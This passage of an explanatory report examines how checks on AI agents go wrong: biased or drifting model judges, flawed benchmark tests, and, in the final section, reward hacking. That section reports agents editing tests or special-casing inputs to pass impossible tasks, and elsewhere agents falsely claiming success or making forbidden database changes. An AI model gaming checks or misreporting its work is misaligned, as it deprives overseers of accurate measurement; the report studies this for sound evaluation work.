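Supporters reply that developers can measure these biases and work around many of them. Ma and colleagues regraded every run with judges from two other model families. The agents' ranking barely changed, and they found no sign that their Claude judge favoured Claude agents. When the shop needs an absolute number, calibration corrects for the judge's strictness. *LLM Judges as Raters* found that 30 to 100 human-scored essays were enough to remove most of the error that calibration could remove.

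Self-preference is most dangerous when a shop chooses a new model for its agent, because one of the candidates may also be the judge. Using a judge from a different model family from the candidates avoids the most obvious conflict.

### Vague and missing criteria

Model judges do worse when a criterion is open to interpretation. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) reports that judges agreed with experts 78% to 84% of the time on whether an output addressed its requirements, but only 50% to 66% of the time on "clear execution". Disagreement among people doesn't explain the whole gap. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), five model judges and three people graded the same answers to questions about culture. Agreement between judges and people was 88% as high as agreement among people on task quality, but only 58% and 66% as high on two subjective rubrics.

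More precise wording helps a judge grade consistently. Jia and colleagues' least consistent judge, which graded plans, scored 0.63 on a measure of agreement between repeated runs, where 1 is perfect. An automatic search for better prompts raised the score to 0.81, often by adding more detailed scoring rules. But a judge can make the same mistake on every run, so the developer still has to check the new wording against human labels.

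A rubric can also leave out the most important failures. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied a working agent that takes food and drink orders. Its judge scored each conversation on intent, brand voice and personalization. In one batch of 100 conversations, the agent's automatic quality gate failed none, while human reviewers found 23 defects, such as mistakes about what was in the customer's basket.

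In a larger set of 220 conversations, the judge wrote 114 notes about faulty order confirmations or baskets, but 113 of them ended up under "brand voice" because the rubric had no category for them. The gate also did not use the judge's scores, and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a hard-coded rule. Better prompts for the three existing criteria would not have fixed this. Zhang and colleagues propose adding the missing categories and connecting them to the gate, but they have not yet tested how much this would help. The shop would make the same kind of mistake if it graded refusals only for tone and then let the agent go live whatever the score.

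### When the judge model changes

A judge can also change while its criteria stay the same. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) compared neighbouring versions of judges on the same proposals, with the same information. After the update from Mistral 3.1 to 3.2, 93% of the scores were identical, so they barely distinguished good proposals from bad ones. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, an upgrade within one model family shifted scores by up to 13% of the scale, and another model became unavailable partway through the study.

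Changing the judge can change the pass rate even when the criteria are yes-or-no. Suppose the shop moves to a newer judge that accepts 48 of the 50 good messages but rejects only 30 of the 50 bad ones. If 80% of the agent's messages are still good, the observed pass rate rises from 76% to 85%, and the agent appears to have improved. A new judge prompt can have a similar effect. *Who Drifted* (2026) simulates an unannounced change of this kind by telling the same model to choose the lower score whenever two scores seem to fit.

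The remedy is to fix the judge's version where the provider allows it, and to keep the labelled messages. Running the new judge on the shop's 100 messages reveals its new sensitivity and specificity, and the corrected pass rate comes out unchanged:

(0.848 + 0.60 − 1) ÷ (0.96 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.80

The shop can regularly rescore a smaller set of labeled messages to check whether the judge has shifted. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, rescoring the same 20 essays detected four of the five shifts. The old labels remain useful because only the judge has changed. After a major change to the agent, the shop needs to label some of the new messages too, since the judge may make different mistakes on them.

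## How often verdicts are wrong

A check written in code can be wrong, just as a judge can, and it will repeat the same mistake on every run. In 2026, several groups rechecked the verdicts of public benchmarks and found many false passes and false fails.

Their percentages are easy to misread, because the share of failures that are wrong depends on the agent as well as the test. Suppose a test for the refund agent rejects 5% of good runs and accepts 10% of bad ones. The shop tries it on 1,000 runs by a weak agent and 1,000 by a strong one:

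| | Weak agent | Strong agent |
|---|---|---|
| Good runs | 500 | 900 |
| Correct fails | 450 | 90 |
| False fails | 25 | 45 |
| Share of fails that are wrong | 5% | **33%** |
| Correct passes | 475 | 855 |
| False passes | 50 | 10 |
| Share of passes that are wrong | **10%** | 1% |

The test is equally accurate in both columns, but a third of the strong agent's recorded failures are false because that agent rarely fails. An audit of a strong agent's recorded failures can therefore find many wrong verdicts even when the test is fairly good.

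### Tests that reject correct fixes

Each task in SWE-bench pairs a bug report with the tests that a human developer submitted with the fix. The developer wrote the tests to confirm that fix, so the tests can reject other fixes that work just as well. In 2024, OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of the tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. According to *Multi-step SWE* (2026), the engineers flagged 61.1% of the tasks they reviewed for tests that might reject valid solutions.

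Many bad tests got through anyway. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published in February, describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they reported. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks, or 82 of them:

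- 49 tasks had overly strict tests, which insist on details of the code that the description doesn't mention.
- 26 tasks had tests for behaviour that the description doesn't request.
- 7 tasks had other problems.

One of the overly strict tests comes from Pylint, a tool for checking Python code. The bug report asks for Pylint's diagrams to show the declared types of variables. The human developer's fix included a new function named `get_annotation`, which the test file imports. An agent that solves the problem without creating a function of that name fails with an import error before any test runs.

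The example of unstated requirements comes from SymPy, a mathematics library. Its function `nthroot_mod` finds numbers whose *n*th power leaves a given remainder. A developer fixed three reported problems with it in one change, and the tests cover all three. The task description includes only one, a missing root of zero. Models often fixed that problem correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

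OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks. If the engineers were right about the 82 they judged flawed, at least 16% of the full benchmark is flawed. Overly strict tests or unstated requirements account for 75 of the 82, or 15% of the benchmark.

Brand and Denain (2025) had earlier made a much lower estimate in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, putting the share of flawed tasks at 5% to 10%. They examined 40 of the 85 tasks that none of five leading agents solved, judged 14 invalid and extrapolated. They tried to judge harshly so that their figure would be an upper bound, but OpenAI's minimum is well above it. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) covers the full benchmark and flags overly strict tests in 117 of the 500 tasks (23%). Relaxing the evaluation tests on flagged tasks allowed 61% of the patches (proposed code changes) that had failed only those tests to pass. Some of these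 patches may still be wrong, because a looser test can also accept bad work.

After its first audit, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks. Later in 2026 it audited that benchmark and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of these broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Human engineers, five per task, put the number at 249, or 34.1%.

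Some of the broken tasks were too easy to pass. In 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks, the flaw the engineers blamed most often was low-coverage tests, which check too little of the requested feature. This helps explain how the best model passed 80.3% of the tasks, or about 587, when the engineers left only 482 unmarked. It must have passed at least 105 broken tasks. Even if it passed all 69 low-coverage tasks, it also passed at least 36 with other flaws. It may have guessed what the hidden tests checked for, or have seen the published solutions in training.

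Tests written specifically for a benchmark may be more accurate. DeepSWE is a coding benchmark from the company Datacurve, and the research group Epoch AI describes its tests as hand-written checks of observable behaviour that don't depend on a specific implementation. In May 2026, VentureBeat reported Datacurve's own comparison. The company drew 30 tasks at random from each benchmark, ran ten model configurations on them, and had a model judge decide whether each patch solved the problem:

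| | SWE-bench Pro | DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|
| Correct patches rejected | 24% | 1.1% |
| Wrong patches accepted | 8.5% | 0.3% |

Datacurve was grading its own product, which is a good reason for caution. But random mistakes by the judge are an unlikely explanation, because the judge almost always agreed with DeepSWE's tests.

### Computer use and tool calls

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examined 150 recorded failures from five benchmarks for agents that operate a computer. Two models reviewed every run, and two groups of people independently reviewed 104 of them, including all those on which the models disagreed. The agent was not at fault in 23 runs (15.3%). In 16 of these, the check had rejected good work, and in the other 7, the task itself was broken.

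| Benchmark | What the check examines | Failures audited | Good work rejected | Broken tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Files and application state | 57 | 8 | 2 |
| WebArena | Answer text, web address, page contents | 23 | 5 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | The same, plus images | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| WorkArena | Records in business software | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| AssistantBench | Answer compared with a reference | 23 | 0 | 5 |

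In one WebArena task, the agent correctly listed the five posts recommending a single book, but the check rejected its answer. One OSWorld task asked for the battery percentage of a virtual machine that had no battery. On AssistantBench, which uses the live web, agents ran into broken search engines and tests meant to block bots.

WorkArena's result is encouraging for the shop, because its checks read business records much as the shop's would read refunds. But finding no errors in 24 failures is still compatible with a true error rate of about 12%. OSWorld also checks the end state, and it rejected eight valid solutions that its designers hadn't anticipated. On the 104 runs reviewed by people, one group of reviewers considered 13.5% of the verdicts wrong and the other 20.2%.

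In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) audited both passes and failures in four benchmarks of tool-calling agents. Three experts reviewed 496 runs and disagreed with 92 verdicts (18.5%). The error rates were 13.5% and 30.5% for the two benchmarks that rely on model judges, and 9.8% and 20% for the two that mostly use code, so neither approach was reliably better.

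Tau2-bench had the lowest rate, with 11 wrong verdicts in 112 runs. Eight were false fails. In one, a customer cancelled two bookings and asked what the remaining flights cost. The agent correctly added $402 and $306 and answered $708. The check searched the agent's message for "1628", a total that included the cancelled flights, so the run failed even though the database and all five expected tool calls were right.

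The other three were false passes, including one that would concern the refund shop. A customer asked to return two orders, and the agent transferred the customer to a human without starting either return. The run passed because the expected final database was unchanged and nothing else in the check required a return.

Vaghasiya and colleagues tested only one agent on each benchmark, so their overall rate of 18.5% may not hold for other agents. They also had an interest in finding faults, because their paper introduces a competing benchmark, but their two tau2-bench examples are specific enough to be convincing.

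### Grading errors that changed the scores

CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers from the papers' code and data. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5's score on it rose from 42% to 95% after researchers fixed grading bugs and switched to a less restrictive harness. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, by the benchmark's developers, separates the two effects. Changing the harness raised the score from 42% to 78%, and correcting the grading raised it from 78% to 95%. About two thirds of the improvement therefore came from the agent solving more tasks, and the rest came from correcting wrong verdicts.

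The grading errors are still instructive. The developers had run each task three times by hand and accepted any answer within a 95% prediction interval. If the three results have mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, the standard interval is:

*m* ± 4.97*s*

When all three runs give the same number, *s* is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point, so even a tiny rounding difference counts as an error. Anthropic mentions an answer of 96.12 that failed because the expected value was 96.124991…. The developers also found vague questions for which the grading accepted only one valid reading. In all, they changed eight verdicts to passes and removed one task that relied on a dataset no longer available online.

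Nobody had noticed these errors while the best agents scored around 20%. Stronger agents solved tasks in ways the developers hadn't expected, and by then most of the remaining failures were grading mistakes. The strong agent in the first table shows the same effect.

Sometimes the test is sound but the software that applies it is faulty. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a public ranking of agents, ran the same nine models on tau-bench's airline tasks with two harnesses, one built for the benchmark and one for general use. On 41 tasks that involve the database, the models scored 13 points lower with the general harness. A developer could easily have concluded that general-purpose agents are worse at customer service.

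Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, traced the gap to the test runner, which compared the databases only if the conversation formally ended, for example when the simulated customer sent a stop signal. The general harness often sent a last message and exited without triggering that ending. As a result, the test runner graded only 51% of the general harness's runs and stored the others as failures. It graded 98% of the specialized harness's runs.

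Liu graded the missing runs under the benchmark's own rule, without rerunning any agents. The general harness's accuracy rose from 30% to 43%, and the gap disappeared. Most of the gain came from tasks whose correct outcome is an unchanged database, which even an agent that does nothing can pass. But 23 of the ungraded runs had made a required change correctly, so the leaderboard had recorded solved tasks as failures. The shop can avoid this by having its test runner count ungraded runs separately from failed ones.

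HAL's saved records also had a fault in how they listed the agent's actions. When the grader replayed the reference solution, it added those calls to the agent's list. Liu found such calls in 68% of 2,334 airline records. In 58 of them, the agent had made no tool calls, but the record showed the full reference sequence. A check for required calls could have passed all 58. HAL's maintainers confirmed these errors within five weeks and added warnings to the leaderboard.

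Correcting a check can also change a ranking. After tau2-bench's developers announced a fix to the grading of its banking tasks, one model moved from ninth place to a tie for fifth. A faulty regrade can change results far more. When Liu regraded four older result files from the telecom tasks, the software failed to recognize the type of agent and left out the customer's tools. The scores fell by 59 to 82 points, but the software still printed them as ordinary results.

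### Patches that pass but are wrong

The tests taken from human fixes also accept wrong code. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified. Thirty leading agents had produced 11,041 patches that passed the original tests, and the stronger tests rejected 2,184 of them (19.78%). In one task, the fix had to convert passwords to text before using them. The original test tried only passwords that were already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed.

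Maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a piece of software, may also reject a patch that works. In a March 2026 study, four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 tasks from three of the twelve projects in SWE-bench Verified. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted. They were not told which patches came from a model, and they approved only 68% of the human ones. The researchers divided each model's approval rate by this baseline, so a model with 34% of its patches approved would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would not have merged about half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

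The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting a patch:

- It didn't fix the reported problem, or the fix had bugs.
- It fixed the problem but broke other code.
- The code was poor, for example because it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions.

Tests are meant to catch the first two problems, so patches rejected for those reasons are false passes. A patch rejected for poor code may still do everything the tests were supposed to check, so the rejection rate overstates how often the tests were wrong about behaviour. The rate does show that a pass is weak evidence that someone will accept the work.

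The researchers stress several limits of the study. Each agent had one attempt, without the chance to respond to feedback that a human developer normally has, and better prompts might prevent many of the complaints about code quality. The maintainers worked without their normal automated review tools, on issues that were often years old. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the share may be different for current models. The researchers also found signs that test scores were rising faster than maintainers' approval, but they consider that evidence weak.

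Other agent benchmarks have lenient checks too. *Veritas* (2026) reports an audit of the official checks in six of them, which confirmed each defect by running a candidate solution. Some defects made a check too strict, but most made it too lenient. In 33 of tau2-bench's 146 tasks, the check accepted a near miss, although it rejected an agent that did nothing. For the refund agent, a near miss might be $80 sent to the wrong card. In another 24 tasks, the database comparison passed an agent that did nothing.

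One check in the audit implemented a sensible metric incorrectly. In the task, an agent has to find genes whose activity differs between groups of samples. The check was supposed to measure precision, but it counted only the true genes, so an agent could have listed every gene it knew of without lowering its score.

### Why the audits disagree

The maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks. They found only one task (3.7%) where the tests had rejected a valid patch. OpenAI's figure of 59.4% is much higher, but it comes from tasks selected because a capable model kept failing them, and unfair tests are more common among such tasks. The maintainers' failed patches came from a pilot and a later check, with no such selection.

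The reviewers also answered different questions. OpenAI's engineers asked whether a task's tests could reject a correct solution, while the maintainers asked whether a particular patch was good enough to merge. A patch that fails an unfair test can still be bad. The maintainers' sample was also small. If it had been random, a 95% confidence interval for one task in 27 would run from about 0.1% to 19%, so the result doesn't rule out a substantial problem.

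The choice of sample also limits which kind of error an audit can find:

| Audit | What it examined | Errors it could find |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, SWE-bench Verified | Tasks that a strong model kept failing | Mainly false fails |
| Dong and colleagues | Runs recorded as failures | False fails only |
| *SWE-ABS* | Patches that passed | False passes only |
| Vaghasiya and colleagues | Runs with either verdict | Both |
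| *Veritas* | Checks, by running candidate solutions | Both |

Read alone, the first two suggest that tests are too strict, while *SWE-ABS* suggests that they are too lenient. Even audits that look for both kinds of error can differ. Vaghasiya and colleagues found more false fails than false passes on tau2-bench because they graded what one agent did. *Veritas* counts a check as defective if it accepts a wrong solution, whether or not any agent has produced one.

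### From benchmarks to a team's own tests

The evidence is strongest for tests written around one known solution, and it shows that these tests can be too strict and too lenient at once. A developer who has just fixed a bug naturally writes a test that uses the names in that fix, as in the Pylint example, and tries only the inputs that come to mind, as in the password example. The resulting test fits that fix well but is unreliable for judging other solutions.

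The shop could easily make the same mistake by turning one good run of case B into a test. If the agent offered a return label in that run, the test might require the word "label" and fail equally good explanations that don't use it. The test might also pass a run in which the agent wrongly refunded order 310.

The shop has some advantages over the people who built SWE-bench. It knows its own policy, can reword an unclear task, and can correct a bad test the same day. But tests written in-house can still be wrong. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) describes a suite of tests for agents that rebuild old software. Its developers found 28 defects in their own checks, including 24 that caused false fails and 2 that caused false passes. In all but one case, they had first blamed the model.

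One of the false passes was serious. The task was to write a program that simulates fluid flow, which normally means dividing the space into a grid and calculating the flow step by step. A 134-line program with no grid earned full marks by evaluating formulas printed in the task's specification. The three strongest models had written real simulations, but the check didn't require one.

That is one research project, and the other audits covered public benchmarks. None of them measured how often a company's private tests for its own agent are wrong. Finding out would take a random sample of passes and fails from such tests at several companies. People who hadn't written the tests would have to label those runs without seeing the verdicts.

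The auditors should also test their opinions by running code. In an audit of 2,265 coding tasks, *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) has an agent check each suspected false fail by writing a patch that follows the task description but differs from the reference solution in the disputed detail. It accepts the false fail only if the tests reject that patch. *TestJack* (2026) checks passes in a similar way. An agent writes new tests and runs them on both the reference solution and the patch that passed. If only the reference solution passes a new test, the original verdict may be a false pass, or the new test may be too strict.

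The shop can do a small version of this audit itself. If it reviews 60 randomly chosen failures and finds no false ones, it can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of its failures are false, since 0.95⁶⁰ is about 0.05. The same result from 60 randomly chosen passes would give it the same confidence about its passes. The experts in Vaghasiya and colleagues' audit took an average of 10.8 minutes per task, so reviewing all 120 runs would take about 22 hours.

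## What a checker needs to see

Any check can be wrong, but a developer still has to choose whether code or a judge gives the verdict, and whether that checker receives only the agent's final text or the full trace. In *Comparative Analysis of Agent Evaluation Frameworks*, Zhang, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) tested three combinations at Amazon.

They used two agents that answer questions about a retail supply chain by writing database queries. One analyses demand forecasts, and the other analyses forecasts of when stock will arrive. The researchers recorded 36 runs of each agent, so every checker graded exactly the same work:

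- The string checks were code. They measured how closely the agent's answer resembled an expected output, and searched its queries for hand-written patterns.
- The text judge was a model that read the answer and a few added pieces of text, such as the query.
- The trace judge was the same model, but it read the full trace.

A domain expert labelled each run on five points, including the query, the choice of tools and the accuracy of the answer. Thirty-three of the 72 runs failed on at least one point.

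| | Failures caught | Failures missed | Good runs failed | Good runs passed | F1 | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| String checks | 33 | 0 | 39 | 0 | 0.63 | 100% |
| Text judge | 29 | 4 | 19 | 20 | 0.72 | 49% |
| Trace judge | 30 | 3 | 4 | 35 | 0.90 | 10% |

The false-alarm rate is the share of good runs that a checker marked as failed. F1 combines precision and recall, as it did for tool calls, but here it measures how well a checker finds failed runs. The string checks marked every run as failed and still got an F1 of 0.63, so an F1 score means little without the false-alarm rate.

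The string checks failed everything because the expected outputs described good behaviour instead of giving a reference answer. For example, the expected output for "What is quantile loss?" was that the agent should explain the concept and not query the database. A correct explanation shares few words with that description. This is a well-known problem with comparing strings, so the failures are weak evidence against code checks in general.

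### Errors that need more than the final text

The two judges caught about the same number of failures overall, but they differed sharply on some kinds of error:

| Kind of error | Failures | Trace judge caught | Text judge caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong query | 28 | 89% | 89% |
| Wrong tool use | 9 | 89% | 11% |
| Inaccurate answer | 6 | 83% | 0% |

On queries, the text judge did as well as the trace judge because its prompt included the query. It did badly where the evidence was missing. Because it received a description of the tool results instead of the data itself, it also rejected 52% of the answers whose claims were well supported, while the trace judge rejected none of them.

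The result for tool use comes from only nine failures. The trace judge caught eight of them and the text judge caught one. With so few cases, the trace judge's true rate could be anywhere from about 52% to nearly 100%, and the text judge's from nearly 0% to 48%. Those ranges don't overlap, so the difference is probably real for these two agents.

The hand-written patterns caught 93% of the demand agent's query errors and none of the other agent's. Many of the demand agent's errors had a recognizable form. The other agent wrote queries that looked normal but left out a necessary value, and nobody had written a pattern for that.

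Later in the study, the demand agent made an error that a reader of the final text would almost certainly miss. It tried to extract the last character of a product number with an instruction that its database doesn't support. The database returned an empty string instead of an error message, so the query matched nothing, and the agent reported that there was no data.

### Labels that changed after a checker objected

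The human reviewer originally passed nine of the 33 failures and changed the labels after a checker flagged them. In four, the agent called its forecasts "well-calibrated" although the data showed a consistent bias. The reviewer didn't know the metric well and had accepted the agent's interpretation. The other five were queries with a faulty filter that still returned correct results. It is hard to tell what was wrong with them, because a sample test case in the paper's appendix includes the same filter in a correct query.

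The four calibration errors show that a judge with a detailed rubric can be a useful second reviewer, but they also make part of the comparison circular. They are four of the six inaccurate answers in the table. The text judge caught none of the six, so the trace judge must have flagged these four, and its 83% therefore largely measures its agreement with itself.

Zhang and colleagues report that leaving out the nine cases lowers the trace judge's detection rate only from 91% to 88%. The small drop is reassuring about the total, but it can't reveal failures that both the reviewer and the judges missed. The paper doesn't describe a second review of runs that the judges had passed.

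Other reviewers have shifted in the same direction. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) had people label web agents' runs, then showed them a judge's reasoning. The reviewers changed 16.6% of their verdicts, nearly all from success to failure. The reasoning may have pointed out real mistakes or simply been persuasive, and only a reviewer who hadn't seen it could tell which.

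The Amazon study has other limits. Both agents came from one company and one line of business. Each agent had one main labeller, and colleagues reviewed only the ambiguous cases. The trace judge came from the toolkit the team had used to build its agents, so the researchers weren't neutral about it.

### Repeatable verdicts can still be wrong

Zhang and colleagues also ran each judge five times on 40 cases, using three different models. The text judge gave the same verdict all five times on an average of 92% of cases, and the trace judge did so on 82%. The researchers consider the judges too unstable to block a release automatically, because one flipped verdict could stop a good version or let a bad one through. They still recommend judges during development, when developers look for patterns across many cases.

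Agreement varied widely around the 82% average. When Qwen3 32B graded style from the trace, its five verdicts agreed on only about 20% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which graded the 72 runs, averaged about 92% agreement across four criteria and never changed its verdict on two of those criteria.

Requiring five matching verdicts is also a strict standard. If a judge departs from its usual verdict 4% of the time, independently on each attempt, all five verdicts will match the usual one on about 82% of cases (0.96⁵). Still, about three of the 72 verdicts would flip each time the cases were judged, so the warning is sound for a release rule that requires every case to pass. Taking the middle of three scores, as the researchers did for the 72 runs, would remove most of those flips.

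Repeating a judgment helps less if most of the changed answers come from a few hard cases. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two small models repeatedly choose the better of two answers to 29 questions. They changed their choice about 14% of the time on average, but only 4% to 6% of the time on the median question. Each model changed its choice more than 20% of the time on eight questions, and on some of those its choice was close to random. It is better to have a person judge cases like those.

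A judge can be very consistent and still be wrong. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), Qwen 3 8B almost always repeated its verdict when it saw the same two answers again, but on one benchmark, swapping the order of the answers changed its verdict on 37% of the pairs. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, found a similar problem with agents. Across 2,160 airline and retail conversations from tau2-bench, a judge gave the same verdict twice 98.2% of the time but agreed with the benchmark's own check of the end state only 56.2% of the time.

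### A judge may not use what it sees

Some faults, such as a skipped identity check, leave no mark on the final text. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a test around such faults, using a simulated refund desk much like the shop's. A script handled each request correctly, and a program then introduced a single fault, such as a skipped eligibility check. Every faulty run therefore had a clean twin, and Mohammadi scored each judge by the difference between them:

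Δ = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their clean twins flagged

A judge that read only the request and the reply flagged 34% to 76% of the faulty runs, depending on the fault, even when the fault hadn't changed the reply. It flagged the clean twins just as often, so Δ was zero and the flags were not evidence that it had detected the faults.

Mohammadi also separated what the judge saw from what it was told to do. The Amazon study couldn't do this, because its two judges had different instructions as well as different evidence. For faults that left the reply unchanged, Δ was:

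| | Told to judge the reply | Told to check each step |
|---|---|---|
| Saw only the reply | 0 | 0 |
| Saw every step | 0.69 | 1.00 |

The judge needed to see the agent's steps, and the right instruction improved it further. But the same judge rarely checked the reply against the steps. When the agent followed the procedure and then added an invented promise, the judge flagged only 9 of 50 runs. It also did worse on a real agent's mistakes. A rule-based checker found 13 faulty runs among 60, and the judge that checked every step flagged only 6 of them. The judge was a small model, so a stronger one might do better on both.

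Larger judges have also failed to use the evidence they were given. Advani gave five models full traces and asked them to separate false claims of success from real successes. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, none scored above 0.65, and giving them the full task specification didn't help. A simple classifier trained on word frequencies scored 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen. The judges tended to treat confident closing language as evidence that the work was done. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, so newer models may be harder to fool.

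Im found the same weakness with forbidden actions. In 11 of the conversations that two people labelled, the agent changed the database when the policy required it to refuse, as if the refund agent had paid the $80 in case B. The main judge passed at least ten of these, even with the full transcript. A stronger judge passed six. When the stronger judge also received the policy, it caught all 11 but failed most of the correct conversations.

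Judges can also be far too strict. In *PROBE* (2026), a judge reported policy violations in 77% of 207 cases, while people found them in 20%. A team therefore can't assume it knows whether its judge will be too strict or too lenient.

Choosing evidence more carefully can help. Rosset and colleagues built a judge that selects the most relevant screenshots for each criterion. It passed 1% of the failed runs in one labelled set and 8% in another, compared with 45% and 60% for an older judge. Giving the older judge the new judge's model lowered its false passes to 10% and 28%, but it then rejected 44% of the good runs in the first set, up from 24%. The new judge still rejected nearly a third of the good runs in each set.

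### Code and judges on the same runs

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a separate layer of code checks isn't worth the effort, because it takes a lot of custom work and misses errors nobody anticipated. Studies that used code written for the specific task mostly suggest the opposite.

*Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used code to detect forbidden actions, such as emailing someone the task hadn't authorized, then gave a judge the full transcript and the source code of the checks. *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared code and a judge on tasks in desktop software, using the same checklist for both. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) had experts label 1,302 runs by web agents and compared the benchmarks' own rules with 12 judges.

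| Study | Measure | Code | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Verdicts that matched people's, of 120 | 113 | 95 |
| Ye and colleagues | Safety violations caught, of 27 | 27 | 15 |
| Im | Forbidden changes caught, without giving judges the policy, of 11 | 11 | 0 to 5 |
| Lù and colleagues | Passes that were right | 84% | 53% to 70% |
| Lù and colleagues | Successful runs that passed | 56% | 72% to 90% |

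The code produced the list of 27 violations in Ye and colleagues' study, so it caught all of them by definition. But two reviewers who didn't know which checker had flagged a run agreed with the code on all 12 violations that the judge missed. The judge could read the rule but didn't apply it reliably, and adding the server's logs to its prompt didn't help it find any of the 12.

Im's code check is the simplest. It checks that the database changed if the task called for a change, and stayed the same if it didn't. The shop could use it in tests, where it knows that case A needs a refund and case B doesn't, but not on a live conversation where nobody has yet decided the right answer. It would also pass an $800 refund in case A, because it doesn't check the amount.

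Wei and colleagues' code did well partly because they had debugged it. They ran 450 practice tasks, compared the code's verdicts with a model's, and traced 76 disagreements to faults in the checks. Fixing most of these raised the code's agreement with people from 85% to 94%. Before the fixes, the code would have matched people on about 102 of the 120 runs, only seven more than the judge. They also left out 17 tasks that code couldn't fully check.

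Code did worse on web tasks, where the rules rejected 44% of the runs that experts considered successful. Judges using models from 2025 or earlier recognized more of the successes, but at least 30% of their passes were wrong. Judges also did well on criteria that have no exact rule, such as the quality of a text. Ye and colleagues compared judges' scores with people's on 300 such items, and 95% matched exactly.

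For the refund agent, this supports using code to check every exact rule and using a judge, whose prompt includes the tool results, only to check the explanation to the customer.

### What a decisive comparison would need

The Amazon checkers differed in method, evidence and instructions all at once. A better study would vary these separately. Code and a judge would each grade the same runs from the final text, from the end state and from the trace, using the same written criteria. People who know the agent would write both the code and the judge's prompt, with equal time for each and a separate set of runs to practise on.

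The graded runs should come from several companies and include mistakes that agents really made. Adding runs with injected faults, each paired with a fault-free copy, would help expose a checker that flags good and bad runs alike. These pairs shouldn't replace the real mistakes, because Mohammadi's judge did much better on injected faults than on a real agent's failures.

At least two experts should label every run before seeing any verdict. If a checker's verdict later casts doubt on a label, another expert who hasn't seen that verdict should settle it. That expert should also review a random sample of the runs that no checker flagged, so that corrections don't all favour the checkers.

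The study would also have to be much larger. Suppose one checker catches 90% of a certain kind of failure and another catches 80%. If they grade separate sets of runs, each set needs about 200 failures of that kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Having both checkers grade the same runs would probably reduce that number, but the Amazon study had only nine failures in tool use and six in accuracy.

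## Agents that pass the check without doing the task

A check can grade today's agent accurately and still become unreliable once passing it is the goal. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop being a good one when it becomes a target. With agents, it can happen in three ways:

- During a run, the agent finds a gap in the check and passes without doing the task.
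- Training rewards passing, so the model learns whatever passes, including shortcuts.
- The model has already seen the answers.

Researchers usually call the first two "reward hacking". Most of the evidence comes from coding agents, which can often read the tests they have to pass. The refund agent can't see its tests, but the shop's developer can. A developer who rewrites the prompt until every test passes is also tuning the agent to the tests.

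### Tests that no honest solution can pass

Shortcuts are hard to count on ordinary tasks because an agent that takes one can pass the same tests as an agent that does the task. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by making the tests contradict the written task, so any agent that passes them all has taken a shortcut. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) uses the same design. In its example, the agent must write a function that recognizes leap years, but one of the five tests wrongly expects 1900 to be a leap year. A correct function fails that test, so the agent can pass all five only by changing the test or treating 1900 as a special case.

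ImpossibleBench alters tasks from two coding benchmarks so that either one expected value is wrong (the "one-off" versions) or two tests contradict each other (the "conflicting" versions). For the 349 tasks taken from SWE-bench Verified, Zhong and colleagues ran the altered tests on the human developer's fix and on the unchanged code, and dropped any task where either passed. The instructions told agents to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if the description and tests disagreed.

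GPT-5 still passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. On shorter, single-file problems from LiveCodeBench, it passed only 2.9% of the one-off versions. Some agents edited the tests, while others wrote code that recognized the tested input or interfered with the comparison.

Those models are now more than a year old, but the design is still in use. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) reports 17 experiments on ImpossibleBench problems with 20,111 agents. Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, tested three recent Claude models on the LiveCodeBench problems:

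| Model | One-off tasks passed | Conflicting tasks passed | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 21.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5.6% | 0% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.3% | 0% | 1.7% |

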